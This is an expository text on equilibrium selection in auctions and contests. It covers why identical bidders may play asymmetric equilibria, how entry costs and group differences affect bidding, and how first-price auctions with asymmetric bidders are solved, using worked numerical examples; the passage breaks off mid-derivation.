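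### Contests without private information

The uniqueness proof relied heavily on private values, because it compared how fast Alice's and Bob's utilities rise with their values. If everyone knows that the prize is worth exactly 1 to each contestant, there are no other values to compare.

In an all-pay contest for such a prize, the contestants have to randomise, as bidders with discrete values do. With two contestants, each chooses a bid uniformly between 0 and 1. A bid of b wins with probability b and costs b, so every bid earns zero on average. With three contestants, there is a symmetric equilibrium in which each bids at most b with probability √b. A bid of b beats both rivals with probability √b × √b = b, so every bid again earns zero on average.

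But two of the three contestants can also bid uniformly, as if the third were absent, while the third always bids 0. If the third bid b instead, it would win with probability b² and lose money on average.

A continuum of equilibria lies between these extremes, one for each t between 0 and 1. The third contestant bids 0 with probability √t and otherwise bids between t and 1. For any b below t, each of the other two bids at most b with probability b/√t. Above t, all three use the symmetric rule. When t = 0.25, the third contestant bids 0 half of the time. Everyone still earns zero on average, so the contestants have no preference among these equilibria. Ozdenoren and Erkurt cite a 1996 result by Baye, Kovenock and de Vries that total spending in such contests uses up the whole value of the prize.

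A little private information removes all but one of these equilibria. If the three values are independent draws from the uniform distribution on [0.99, 1.01], the symmetry theorem for all-pay auctions applies, and the only equilibrium is close to the one in which all three contestants use the √b rule. This gives a reason to select the symmetric equilibrium in the contest without private information. The argument does not carry over to the earlier entry game, where the equilibria with one firm in and one firm out remained when the firms had private costs.

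Zero profits also make asymmetric equilibria possible in search contests, where players draw values at a cost and submit one. The less choosy players earn nothing at any threshold below the choosier players' threshold, so they are willing to use whichever one keeps the choosier players willing to use theirs. Such equilibria cannot exist with two players. Suppose that player 1 accepts draws more readily than player 2. A draw at player 1's threshold can never win, so player 1 earns zero. With a cost of c per draw and a prize of W, this happens only if player 2 accepts each draw with probability 2c/W. Player 2 is then indifferent at its own threshold only if player 1 accepts with the same probability, which contradicts the assumption that player 1 accepts more readily.

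The asymmetric equilibria also depend on unlimited search. If each player can take only a fixed number of draws and submit the best one, every player makes a profit, and Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that the only equilibrium is symmetric.

### Paying to take part

Many auctions require bidders to spend money before they can bid, for example on a site survey or a detailed proposal. Tan and Yilankaya (2003), in *Equilibria in Second Price Auctions with Participation Costs*, study a second-price auction in which bidders know their values, decide simultaneously whether to pay an entry cost c, and do not see who else has entered. An entrant can do no better than bid its value, so each bidder only has to choose a cutoff value above which it enters. There is always exactly one symmetric equilibrium, and whether asymmetric equilibria also exist depends on the shape of the value distribution F.

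Let Alice's cutoff be a and Bob's be b, with a below b. At a value of exactly a, Alice can win only if Bob stays out, and she then pays nothing. She is indifferent about entering if

aF(b) = c.

At a value of exactly b, Bob gets the item for free if Alice stays out. If she enters with a value y below b, he wins and pays y. He is indifferent if

bF(a) + ∫ₐᵇ (b − y) dF(y) = c.

Suppose first that F(v) = v², so that high values are more common than low ones. The conditions become

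ab² = c and b³/3 + 2a³/3 = c.

Writing r for a/b and equating the two left-hand sides gives 2r³ − 3r + 1 = 0, which factors into (r − 1)(2r² + 2r − 1) = 0. One solution is r = 1, the shared cutoff. The other is r = (√3 − 1)/2, so a = 0.366b. At an entry cost of about 0.187, the shared cutoff is 0.57, while in the asymmetric equilibrium Alice enters at values above 0.29 and Bob only at values above 0.80. (If the cost is higher than 0.366, Bob never enters, and Alice enters whenever her value exceeds the cost.)

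In this equilibrium, Alice nets 0.249 on average and Bob nets 0.028, compared with 0.083 each when they share a cutoff. There is a second equilibrium with their roles swapped.

If values are uniform, so that F(v) = v, the conditions become ab = c and ab + (b − a)²/2 = c, which can both hold only if a = b. Bob never entering is not an equilibrium either, because at a value of 1 he would profit by entering. The only equilibrium is therefore the shared cutoff √c.

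Tan and Yilankaya prove that the uniform case lies on a boundary. If F is concave, no asymmetric equilibrium exists, and if it is strictly convex, one always does. The first half has a short proof for two bidders. After integration by parts, Bob's condition says that aF(a) plus the area under F between a and b is at most c, which equals aF(b). F is higher than F(a) throughout that interval, so the area is greater than (b − a)F(a). It follows that aF(b) is greater than bF(a), or

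F(b)/b > F(a)/a.

For a concave F that starts at zero, F(v)/v never rises with v, so this is impossible.

With more bidders and a strictly convex F, any division of the bidders into two groups has an equilibrium in which each group uses its own cutoff. Ten identical bidders, for example, could split into one and nine or into five and five. Some distributions also allow three cutoffs. Tan and Yilankaya give an example with three bidders, F(v) = (v + v⁵)/2 and a cost of 0.15, in which the cutoffs are about 0.39, 0.80 and 0.86.

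The concavity condition is stricter than it looks because F must be concave all the way down to zero. If values are uniform between 0.5 and 1, F is flat up to 0.5 and then rises, so it is convex around that point and asymmetric equilibria reappear. By contrast, when there is a reserve price, strict convexity no longer guarantees that asymmetric equilibria exist.

Entry costs can break symmetry in first-price auctions too. In *Participation Constraints in First-Price Auctions*, Cao, Hsueh and colleagues (2023) let bidders have private information about both their values and their entry costs. They find a unique symmetric equilibrium but show that asymmetric ones may also exist, as Cao, Tan and colleagues (2016) had found for second-price auctions in *Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions with Private Participation Costs*. A first-price winner pays its own bid, so the asymmetry doesn't depend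 on the second-price payment rule. The earlier proof started from a value at which Alice's and Bob's strategies meet, but when entry is costly, Bob can go straight from staying out to bidding more than Alice, so the strategies cross without meeting.

### Reasons to select the symmetric equilibrium

The usual justification for selecting the symmetric equilibrium is that identical agents have no way to decide who plays which role. Nalebuff and Riley give the example of animals fighting over food or territory. They observe that an asymmetric equilibrium is impossible in a completely homogeneous population, because an animal cannot tell whether it should be the aggressive contestant or the passive one.

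A visible difference, such as colour, is enough to support an asymmetric equilibrium even if it has no effect on anyone's payoff. *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points* (Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, 2008) formalises this. The players share a way of describing the game, called a frame, which determines which symmetries remain. A focal point, meaning an outcome that stands out enough for players to coordinate on it, must respect those symmetries. If a seller publishes a numbered list of bidders, the bidders' payoffs are as symmetric as before, but everyone can now follow the rule "the first on the list bids aggressively".

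Another justification is that some asymmetric equilibria require implausible bids. In the second-price auction where Alice bids 1 and Bob bids 0, Bob would never do worse by bidding his value, and he could do better if Alice bid less than expected. If he bids his value, Alice no longer wants to bid 1. Hartline concludes that when a game has an equilibrium in dominant strategies, which are optimal whatever the others do, one can assume agents play it.

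That rules out the asymmetric equilibria in second-price auctions with private values, but not the others. In the entry game, every entrant already bids its value. In the wallet game, some of Alice's bids are higher than the two wallets could be worth, but she could cap her bid at the contents of her own wallet plus 100, the most that Bob's can hold. She would still win in the same cases, so the equilibrium does not depend on the excessive bids.

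Allowing for small mistakes is a more discriminating test, and it undermines the asymmetric equilibria of search contests, as Ozdenoren and Erkurt noted. In Nalebuff and Riley's model of the war of attrition, values have an upper limit and each contestant has a small probability of being too enraged ever to concede. If the contestants are identical, only the symmetric equilibrium remains. Because a rival may never give up, even a contestant with the highest value must concede at some finite time. This time must be the same for both contestants, and only one solution meets that condition.

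Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero prove that this change is mathematically equivalent to Amann and Leininger's, in which the winner's own bid has some weight. They conclude that both select a single equilibrium if and only if values have an upper limit, which would leave Riley's exponential example unresolved. The "only if" part is hard to accept. If the contestants differ and there is a small chance that a rival never concedes, the equilibrium equations imply that all of one contestant's types concede before some finite time. The other contestant's highest types then have no reason to wait any longer, so they all concede at that moment. A rival with a high enough value would gain by outlasting them, so the proposed strategies are not an equilibrium.

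Evolutionary biologists arrive at symmetric strategies differently. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) look for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no mutant can improve on once the whole population has adopted it. They conclude that in symmetric contests this strategy is likely to be mixed. The strategy is symmetric by definition, because a single population adopts a single strategy. This definition suits contestants who meet at random and cannot tell which role they are in.

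In the entry game, whether the symmetric equilibrium is stable depends on whether bidders know their role. With F(v) = v² and an entry cost of 0.187, as before, the symmetric equilibrium cutoff is about 0.572. Suppose all bidders come from one large population. If their common cutoff is slightly above 0.572, entering is profitable even at values just below the cutoff, so the cutoff falls. If it is slightly below 0.572, it rises. The symmetric equilibrium is therefore stable in this case, as long as the population adjusts gradually.

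Now suppose Alice and Bob are the same two bidders every time, and they take turns choosing the best cutoff against the other's current one. If Bob starts at 0.58, Alice's best reply is 0.557. Bob then raises his cutoff to 0.600, Alice lowers hers to 0.520, and they continue until Bob is at 0.80 and Alice is at 0.29. Near the shared cutoff, when one bidder moves, the other moves about twice as far in the opposite direction, so small mistakes grow. Near the asymmetric equilibrium, each response is smaller than the change before it, so small mistakes die out and the equilibrium is stable.

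### What can give identical agents different roles

Bidders who meet repeatedly can take on different roles based on how they bid in the past. In the wallet game, the aggressive bidder earns far more than the cautious one, so a bidder has good reason to build a reputation for aggression. Rasmusen cites a 1988 model by Bikhchandani in which building such a reputation is profitable over a series of auctions. Maskin and Riley observe something similar in Riley's war of attrition, where the aggressive contestant's gain increases with its aggression.

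Rasmusen (2017), in *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games*, supposes that one player has a small probability of being able to make only one particular move. That player can then build a reputation by pretending to be constrained, and the others coordinate with it. This can lead to an efficient outcome when the players mainly want to coordinate. In the repeated battle of the sexes, where each player prefers a different way of coordinating, the same uncertainty reduces efficiency by eliminating the pure-strategy equilibria.

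Animals can use visible differences in the same way. Nalebuff and Riley suggest that asymmetric equilibria explain pecking orders based on traits such as age. The theory implies that these orders are not absolute, because a passive contestant with a high enough value still mounts a serious challenge. Nalebuff and Riley also show that every equilibrium in the continuum is strict, so any deviation lowers a contestant's expected payoff and mutants cannot invade. The exception is the limiting case in which one side never concedes and the other always concedes at once. In that case, an aggressive contestant who was secretly prepared to give up later would do just as well, so nothing would keep the threat credible.

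Agents may also want different roles because the symmetric equilibrium is wasteful. In John Maynard Smith's original war of attrition, both contestants are known to value the prize equally. In the symmetric equilibrium, fighting uses up the full value of the prize on average, so neither contestant gains from competing. Nalebuff and Riley imagine two colours of a bird species that compete for territory in the same trees. If each colour aggressively defends a different part of the tree and is passive in the other, both lose less from fighting.

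How much the contestants gain by playing different strategies depends on the distribution of values. With uniform values on [0,1], there is an equilibrium in which Alice, at value v, waits as long as Bob would at value 4v/(1 + 3v). She nets 0.290 on average and he nets 0.072. A bird that was aggressive half of the time would average 0.181, slightly more than the 0.167 it would get in the symmetric equilibrium. In Riley's exponential example there is no gain. When γ is 4, the aggressive contestant averages 0.8 and the passive one 0.2, so their average is 0.5, which is what each gets when they share a strategy. They fight less, but the prize goes more often to the contestant who values it less, and the two effects cancel out.

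In the entry game with F(v) = v² and a cost of 0.187, the bidders and the seller together get 0.507 on average in the asymmetric equilibrium, against 0.499 with a shared cutoff, because the bidders spend less on entry. Bob would not agree to it for a single auction, since he would lose two thirds of his expected profit. Over many auctions, he and Alice could alternate roles, and each would average about 0.139, compared with 0.083 from sharing a cutoff. Tan and Yilankaya note that bidders can use the asymmetric equilibria in this way to collude in repeated auctions.

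The seller might also want to assign roles. *Optimal Auctions with Simultaneous and Costly Participation* (Celik and Yilankaya) shows that when entry is costly, an asymmetric equilibrium of an ordinary second-price auction can, under some conditions, give the seller the highest profit of any auction. The rules of this auction treat all bidders alike, so the seller would have to influence which equilibrium they play.

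Identical agents can take turns while using the same strategy. Suppose that the two identical firms from the earlier entry game, where a lone entrant makes a profit of 0.6, face their choice every month and both follow the rule "randomise until exactly one of us has entered, then alternate". Chance decides which firm goes first, and from then on each averages 0.3 a month, compared with zero in the symmetric equilibrium of the one-month game. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers, in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, show that when players are patient, requiring them to share a strategy rules out almost none of the feasible payoffs, although it does restrict which payoffs they can achieve in equilibrium. An observer who saw one firm enter in odd months and the other in even months could easily conclude that their strategies differ, even though both follow the same rule.

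## When a difference between groups changes how agents should play

Identical agents can usually share a strategy, even in games where they may also play differently, but agents from different groups often cannot. A large firm and a small firm that value a contract equally still face different competition, because each has the other as its rival. Whether this forces them to bid differently depends on what they know about their rivals' groups, whether the rules take groups into account, whether a bidder's best bid depends on its rivals and, in some contests, how many agents take part.

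Bidders often know a lot about their rivals' groups. Roughgarden and colleagues mention the market shares of competing companies. Hubbard and Kirkegaard (2015), in *Asymmetric Auctions with More Than Two Bidders*, list differences that empirical researchers have used, such as a firm's distance from the project, its experience and its backlog of work. Maskin and Riley (2000), in *Asymmetric Auctions*, observe that competing contractors tend to have the same information about a project but different costs. If part of that difference is common knowledge, two contractors with the same costs have different beliefs about their rivals. The statistical model in *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auction Models* (2014) also assumes that all bidders know about the asymmetry in advance.

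### One strategy for two known groups

Let Alice be one of *a* bidders who draw their values independently from a distribution F, and let Bob be one of *b* bidders who draw theirs from G. Everyone knows *a*, *b*, F and G. Values in both groups start at zero, and the distributions have densities f and g. Suppose that all the bidders use the same strategy β, which rises with value. If Alice bids as if her value were z, she beats the other a − 1 members of her group and all b members of Bob's with probability

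F(z)^(a−1) × G(z)^b.

For Bob, the probability is F(z)^a × G(z)^(b−1). Alice and Bob share all their other rivals, so the only difference is that she has to beat him and he has to beat her. They don't need to know which rival belongs to which group, because each can work out the number of rivals in each group by subtracting themselves from their own group's size.

In a first-price auction, z = v must be the best choice for both bidders, which requires

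β′(v)/(v − β(v)) = (a − 1) f(v)/F(v) + b g(v)/G(v) for Alice, and

β′(v)/(v − β(v)) = a f(v)/F(v) + (b − 1) g(v)/G(v) for Bob.

The left sides are the same, so the right sides must be too, and subtracting one from the other leaves

f(v)/F(v) = g(v)/G(v)

at every value that both groups can have. The ratio f/F measures the percentage by which a slightly higher bid improves the chance of beating a rival from Alice's group, and g/G does the same for Bob's. If the ratios are equal everywhere, F and G are proportional. If the two groups also have the same highest value, both distributions equal 1 there, so they are identical.

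For example, suppose Alice and Bob are the only bidders, and their values on [0,1] have distribution functions F(v) = v for Alice and G(v) = v² for Bob. If both bid half their value, Bob's bid is a best reply but Alice's is not. At a value of 0.60 she bids 0.30, wins with probability 0.36 and earns 0.108 on average. By bidding 0.40, she would win with probability 0.64 and earn 0.128. Bob's values tend to be high, so a higher bid improves her chances more than it would improve his. Maskin and Riley prove that in equilibrium the weaker of two bidders bids closer to its value whenever the ratio of the stronger bidder's distribution function to the weaker one's rises with value, as it does here, where the ratio is v²/v = v.

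In an all-pay contest, the equilibrium condition is that β′(v) equals v times the slope of the probability of winning. Alice's and Bob's probabilities must therefore have the same slope at every shared value. Both start at zero, so they must be equal, and

F^(a−1) G^b = F^a G^(b−1)

holds only if F = G.

The argument also covers rank-order contests with several prizes. Under a shared strategy, Alice's and Bob's expected prizes differ only because of their chances of beating each other. The difference is G(z) − F(z) multiplied by the average gain from finishing one place higher, given the other contestants' output. This difference must again be zero at every shared value, so F = G unless all prizes are equal.

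Even if two groups have no values in common, they cannot share an increasing strategy in equilibrium in an all-pay contest. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, give the example of two contestants whose values are drawn uniformly from [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1]. If both follow the same increasing strategy, the contestant with the lower range always loses and would do better to make no effort.

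### When only the highest values differ

The first-price condition has an exception when Alice's values are uniform on [0,1] and Bob's on [0,2]. On the range they share, F(v) = v and G(v) = v/2, so both ratios equal 1/v. With only these two bidders, both conditions give the strategy v/2 for values up to 1. If Bob always bids half his value, Alice's best response is to bid half of hers.

The contradiction comes from Bob's values above 1. Alice never bids more than 0.50, so Bob has no reason to bid more than that either. But if he bids exactly 0.50 whenever his value is above 1, he makes that bid half of the time, and Alice then wants to bid slightly more. At a value of 0.90, a bid of 0.45 earns her 0.20 on average, while a bid just above 0.50 always wins and earns almost 0.40.

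Maskin and Riley use a similar pair of distributions to explain how the bids adjust. Bob lowers his bids, which packs them into a narrower range, so a small increase in Alice's bid now beats more of them. Alice responds by raising her bids, so in equilibrium she bids more than Bob does at the same value. When both have a value of 0.50, she bids 0.263 and he bids 0.239.

The argument changes slightly if Bob's group has several members, because they still compete with one another at values above 1. Suppose two bidders have values uniform on [0,1] and two have values uniform on [0,2]. A shared strategy would have to bid 3v/4 for any value v up to 1, so Alice would bid 0.75 at a value of 1. At higher values, each member of Bob's group competes only with the other member, but Alice would compete with both if she bid above 0.75. She therefore gains more from bidding higher than they do. Raising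 her bid from 0.75 to 0.81 increases her expected payoff from 0.063 to 0.069.

Hubbard and Kirkegaard derive a formula for the weaker group's highest bid in such auctions. In this example, that bid is 0.81. A member of Bob's group bids 0.81 at a value of about 1.19, and members with higher values bid more than anyone in Alice's group ever does.

The exception does not arise in all-pay contests. With the same two distributions and only two contestants, Alice's condition gives β′(v) = v/2 and Bob's gives β′(v) = v, so the two conflict even at low values. The percentage improvement in the chance of winning matters in a first-price auction because a bidder pays only when it wins, whereas the absolute improvement matters in an all-pay contest because everyone pays regardless of who wins.

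Bidders in a first-price auction can occasionally share a strategy in which bids stop rising with value. In the earlier example with values on [0,1] and [3,4], if both bidders followed the rule "bid your value, but never more than 1", neither could gain by deviating.

### When nobody knows the group sizes

Now suppose that each agent belongs to the first group with probability μ, independently of the others, and learns only its own group and type. Alice can't infer anything about Bob's group from her own. If she and Bob have the same type, they face the same competition, whichever groups they belong to.

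A rival's type then follows the mixture distribution

H(v) = μF(v) + (1 − μ)G(v).

If all agents use the same increasing strategy, an agent that acts as type v beats all n − 1 rivals with probability H(v)^(n−1). Expanding this power gives a weighted average of F(v)^j × G(v)^(n−1−j), where j is the number of rivals in the first group and the weights are the probabilities of each j. Each term is the chance of winning when j is known. Members of both groups face the same average, but they would act differently if they knew j.

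Elkind and colleagues prove this for rank-order contests in which everyone can win every prize. All agents use the strategy given by the earlier output formula, with the mixture H in place of the single distribution of abilities. This is the only equilibrium by Chawla and Hartline's uniqueness theorem, which applies because the contest treats everyone alike and the abilities are independent draws from H. Elkind and colleagues assume that μ, F and G are known from past contests, so the agents know what the field usually looks like but not who is competing this time.

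Take an all-pay contest between two agents. Each has an equal chance of coming from a group with values uniform on [0,1] or from one with values uniform on [0, 1/2]. H(v) is 3v/2 up to a value of 1/2 and (1 + v)/2 above it. Effort rises at the rate v × H′(v), so the shared strategy is

3v²/4 for values up to 1/2, and 1/8 + v²/4 for higher values.

An agent with value 1 therefore exerts effort of 0.375. If she learned that her rival came from the lower group, and the rival still followed this strategy, she would cut her effort to 0.188, which is enough to beat any effort the rival would exert. The rival would then adjust too, and they would no longer follow the shared strategy.

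Celis and colleagues solve the contest in which both agents know that one agent's value is uniform on [0,1] and the other's is uniform on [0,ρ]. When ρ is 1/2, an agent with value v exerts effort v^(3/2)/3 if it is from the higher group and 8v³/3 if it is from the lower group.

| Value | Effort if groups are unknown | Known: agent from [0,1] | Known: agent from [0, 1/2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.021 |
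| 0.4 | 0.120 | 0.084 | 0.171 |
| 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.118 | 0.333 |
| 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.333 | – |

At a value of 0.4, the agent from the lower group works twice as hard as the other would. At low values, the formulas in Celis and colleagues' paper imply that it works less than the other would, because it has little chance against a rival from the higher group. With ρ = 1/2, this happens below 0.25, where the two strategies cross. The paper nevertheless concludes that the agent from the lower group works at least as hard at every value.

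Ignoring the groups can also lead to bad predictions. An organiser who wrongly believed that both agents had values uniform on [0,1] would expect the higher of the two efforts to average 0.25. By the formula Celis and colleagues derive, the true average is ρ/(2(1 + ρ)), which is 0.167 when ρ is 1/2 and 0.222 when ρ is 0.8.

Randomly assigning agents to groups is not enough to make a shared strategy possible. If a coin toss puts one of two agents in the higher group and the other in the lower one, each can infer its rival's group from its own, even though the two were identical before the toss. The same problem arises, less sharply, whenever group membership is correlated, because an agent's own group then gives it information about its rivals' groups.

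This matters for Celis and colleagues' comparison of contests with fixed and random group sizes. They state that the random version has the same equilibrium as a contest between identical agents, which is correct if no agent learns the sizes before choosing an effort. But in their formal definition, each agent knows the sizes of both groups. Agents who knew the randomly drawn sizes would be playing a contest with fixed groups, where the earlier proof rules out a shared strategy.

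### Rules that tell the groups apart

If the rules depend on group membership, agents in different groups may play differently even when membership is hidden. When Elkind and colleagues reserve some prizes for one group, its members produce at least as much as other agents of the same ability, although nobody can see anyone else's group.

Rules can also divide bidders who started out identical. Some governments favour certain firms, such as small businesses, when they award contracts. Hubbard and Kirkegaard analyse a first-price auction in which a favoured bidder who wins pays only a fraction r of its bid. Its profit from winning with a bid of x is

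v − rx = r(v/r − x),

so it bids exactly as an ordinary bidder with value v/r would. If all values are uniform on [0,1] and favoured bidders get a 10% discount, their rivals in effect face bidders with values uniform on [0, 1.11]. When everyone knows who gets the discount, this is an auction with two known groups, and the groups need different strategies.

If each bidder received the discount independently and in secret, they could all use the same strategy based on v/r, where r is 1 for those who pay full price. Two bidders with the same v would still bid differently if only one had the discount.

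A difference in group size can have the same effect when groups compete as teams. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (2025) considers two teams of different sizes whose members all draw their values from the same distribution. Players' only opponents are the members of the other team, so members of the smaller team face more opponents. Each team therefore has its own equilibrium strategy, and members of the larger team may invest nothing at low values where members of the smaller team do invest.

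### When the rivals' distributions do not matter

In a second-price auction with private values, bidding one's value is optimal whatever the other bidders do. A bidder therefore has no use for information about their groups. If Alice's values are uniform on [0,1] and Bob's on [0,2], both can still bid their values, and Bob simply wins more often, 75% of the time. The same is true of an ascending auction, where Maskin and Riley note that a bidder stays in until the price reaches its value. (The lopsided equilibria of second-price auctions survive as well, but the groups do not create them.)

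A shared strategy can remain an equilibrium when groups differ, even if it isn't dominant. In the earlier wallet game, each bidder bids twice the contents of their own wallet. Suppose that Alice's wallet holds up to 100 and Bob's up to 200. If both still bid twice what they have, the one with the fuller wallet wins and pays twice what the other wallet holds, which is less than the total in both wallets. The loser could win only by paying more than that total. Neither bidder would change their bid even after seeing both wallets, so the probability of each amount doesn't matter.

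First-price auctions and all-pay contests lack this property. A bidder who could see the other bids would nearly always want to change its own, so its best bid depends on how likely its rivals are to make each possible bid, and those probabilities depend on the rivals' groups.

### Large numbers of agents

The difference between what Alice and Bob face comes from a single rival, so it might fade when there are many agents. Celis and colleagues study a contest for a fixed share of places, such as university admissions. Effort lowers every agent's payoff, whether or not they get a place, and the places go to those who exert the most effort. A known fraction of the agents belongs to a disadvantaged group whose members expect less from being selected, for example because they expect lower wages.

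Suppose that half of the agents have values uniform on [0, 1], half have values uniform on [0, 0.8], and there is one place for every five agents. With 20 agents, Alice from the higher group and Bob from the lower one share 18 rivals. They also compete with each other, which is harder for Bob because Alice's value tends to be higher. If everyone followed the same rising strategy, this difference would matter only when exactly three of the 18 shared rivals did better, leaving one place between Alice and Bob. With a value of 0.71, Alice would be about 4 percentage points more likely to get a place than Bob would be with the same value. With 1,200 agents, the shared rivals rarely leave exactly one place, so the gap is only half a percentage point.

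This works fully only if the number of places grows with the number of agents. With a single prize, both chances would shrink as more agents joined, but at this value Alice's would stay 25% higher than Bob's.

Celis and colleagues prove that in the limit both groups use the same strategy. There is a threshold t, and agents with values above t exert effort of exactly t, while the others do nothing. With F₁ and F₂ as the two groups' distributions, α as the fraction in the disadvantaged group and c as the share of agents who get places, the threshold solves

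(1 − α)F₁(t) + αF₂(t) = 1 − c.

The left side is the mixture distribution from the contest with random groups, so fixed and random group sizes give the same result in the limit. In the example, t is 0.71. Although both groups follow the same strategy, 29% of the agents in the higher group get places, compared with 11% in the lower group.

The limit strategy is not close to an equilibrium when the number of agents is finite. About half of the time, by chance, too few agents have values above the threshold t to fill the places. An agent with a low value could then get a leftover place with almost no effort. In one example by Celis and colleagues, half of the agents get places, and an agent with value 0.2 who exerts effort 0.01 succeeds about half of the time, for an expected payoff of roughly 0.09. To prevent this, they have agents with values slightly below t exert effort t as well, so that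 there are almost always enough competitors. An agent can then gain at most an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n/n) by deviating, where n is the number of agents.

This proves that agents can share a strategy from which nobody gains much by deviating, but not that the exact equilibrium strategies are close to that strategy or to each other. Celis and colleagues also ran simulations with 20 to 1,200 agents, in which each group repeatedly adjusted its strategy towards a best reply. They report that with 600 or more agents, the groups' strategies nearly match the limit strategy. However, the simulations started from a smoothed version of the limit strategy, and with the step size they report, about 90% of that starting point remains after all 500 rounds. The close match is therefore weak evidence about where the equilibrium lies.

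### One strategy per group

When two known groups cannot share a strategy, the members of each group can still share one among themselves. The within-group version of Chawla and Hartline's theorem implies that they must do so in a first-price auction with independent values. Celis and colleagues apply the same result to their contests, while Hubbard and Kirkegaard rely on Lebrun's 2006 paper for the same conclusion in first-price auctions.

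Lebrun (1999) proved in *First Price Auctions in the Asymmetric N Bidder Case* that a first-price auction has an equilibrium when bidders' values follow different distributions, and that bidders essentially do not randomise in any equilibrium. He also gave conditions under which the equilibrium is unique when each bidder's value follows one of two distributions.

Finding a separate strategy for each group is harder than finding one shared strategy. *The averaging principle* (2012) notes that identical bidders require a single differential equation, while bidders who differ require a system with one equation per bidder. Grouping identical bidders reduces the system to one equation per group. With two groups, the equations must still be solved together, because each group's best bid depends on how quickly the other group's bids rise with value.

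## First-price auctions with two or more groups

When Alice's and Bob's groups need separate strategies, we have to solve for two bid functions together to find an equilibrium of a first-price auction. The equations are simpler if we write value as a function of bid. Let φ(x) be the value at which members of Alice's group bid x, and ψ(x) the value at which members of Bob's group bid x. A bid of x then beats a given member of Alice's group with probability F(φ(x)) and a given member of Bob's group with probability G(ψ(x)).

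With a bidders in Alice's group and b in Bob's, Alice's average payoff from bidding x at value v is

(v − x) × F(φ(x))^(a−1) × G(ψ(x))^b.

As before, the percentage gain in her chance of winning from a slightly higher bid must equal the percentage loss in her profit. Let p be the slope of ln F(φ(x)) and q the slope of ln G(ψ(x)). The conditions are

(a − 1)p + bq = 1/(φ − x) for Alice, and

ap + (b − 1)q = 1/(ψ − x) for Bob.

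Solving for p and q gives

p = [b/(ψ − x) − (b − 1)/(φ − x)] / (a + b − 1), and

q = [a/(φ − x) − (a − 1)/(ψ − x)] / (a + b − 1).

Since p equals φ′f(φ)/F(φ) and q equals ψ′g(ψ)/G(ψ), these are coupled differential equations for φ and ψ. With one bidder in each group, they simplify to p = 1/(ψ − x) and q = 1/(φ − x).

Large deviations don't raise Alice's payoff either. If she has value v, the slope of the logarithm of her payoff at a bid of x is 1/(φ(x) − x) − 1/(v − x). This slope is positive when φ(x) is below v and negative when φ(x) is above v, so her payoff rises up to her equilibrium bid and falls after it.

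### Where the bid functions start and end

If values in both groups start at zero, so do the bids, and φ(0) = ψ(0) = 0. If the groups' lowest values differ and the group with the higher minimum has at least two members, the bids that can win start at that minimum, because those members compete with one another. They start lower if that group has only one member. For example, if the only bidders are Alice, whose value is uniform on [0,1], and Bob, whose value is uniform on [0.5, 1.5], then Bob can bid less than 0.5 when his value is 0.5 and still win if Alice's value is low. A bid of x beats her with probability x and earns him an expected (0.5 − x)x, which is largest at x = 0.25, so this is the lowest bid that can win. If Alice's group had two bidders, it would be 1/3.

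If Bob's lowest value were 2 or more, he would always bid 1 and win, as in the earlier example with values on [0,1] and [3,4]. Maskin and Riley call this the "Getty effect", after the wealthy art museum known for outbidding its rivals.

At the other end, two bidders must have the same highest bid, because a bidder whose highest bid exceeded the other's could lower it and still win for certain. Groups of any size also share a highest bid if they share a highest value. At this top bid, φ and ψ equal the groups' highest values. These values are known, but the top bid is not. Solving the auction therefore means finding a top bid from which the equations lead back to the right starting point. (Under the uniqueness conditions described earlier, only one top bid does.)

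### An example solved by hand

In the earlier example, Alice's value is uniform on [0,1] and Bob's on [0,2]. The equations become

φ′(ψ − x) = φ and ψ′(φ − x) = ψ.

Adding them shows that φψ and x(φ + ψ) have the same slope. Both are zero at a bid of zero, so they are equal everywhere:

φψ = x(φ + ψ).

At the top bid φ is 1 and ψ is 2, so the top bid is 2/3. Using the same relation to eliminate ψ leaves x²φ′ = φ(φ − x), and the solution that reaches 1 at x = 2/3 is

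φ(x) = 2x/(1 + 3x²/4), with ψ(x) = 2x/(1 − 3x²/4).

It is often useful to match each of Alice's values with the value at which Bob makes the same bid. Here the matching function is k(v) = v/√(1 − 3v²/4), where v is Alice's value, and Alice beats Bob whenever his value is below k(v).

| Value v | Alice's bid | Bob's bid | k(v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.127 | 0.124 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.263 | 0.239 | 0.55 |
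| 0.75 | 0.426 | 0.342 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.553 | 0.397 | 1.44 |
| 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.431 | 2.00 |
| 1.50 | – | 0.568 | – |
| 2.00 | – | 0.667 | – |

At low values, Alice and Bob both bid close to half their value. The difference between their bids grows as their values rise. At the top of Alice's range, she bids two thirds of her value, while Bob bids 43% of his if he has the same value. With a value of 0.90, Alice bids 0.553 and beats Bob even when his value is 1.40. This bid earns her 0.249 on average, compared with 0.239 from bidding half her value and 0.233 from bidding 0.667 and winning for certain.

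Jin and Lu credit this equilibrium to Vickrey's 1961 paper. But Kaplan and Zamir (2007), in *Asymmetric First-Price Auctions with Uniform Distributions*, trace it to a 1967 paper by Griesmer, Levitan and Shubik. Vickrey had solved the case in which everyone knows one bidder's value. Suppose that Bob's value is known to be 1 and Alice's is uniform on [0,1]. Bob has to randomise, since Alice could otherwise predict his bid and go just above it. His lowest serious bid is 0.50, which earns him 0.25, so every other bid he makes must earn him 0.25 too. This requires

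(1 − x)φ(x) = 1/4,

and φ reaches 1 at a bid of 0.75. Alice therefore bids 1 − 1/(4v) at any value above 1/2. With a value of 0.80, for example, she bids 0.69.

### Why the weak side bids closer to its value

Alice bids more than Bob at every value they share. This holds for any two bidders when the ratio G/F rises with value, a condition that Maskin and Riley call conditional stochastic dominance. Under this condition, if we learn that both bidders' values are below some level, Bob's is still more likely to be high. Equivalently, g/G is larger than f/F at every shared value.

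A short argument shows why this ordering is the right one. Subtracting Alice's condition from Bob's gives

p − q = 1/(ψ − x) − 1/(φ − x),

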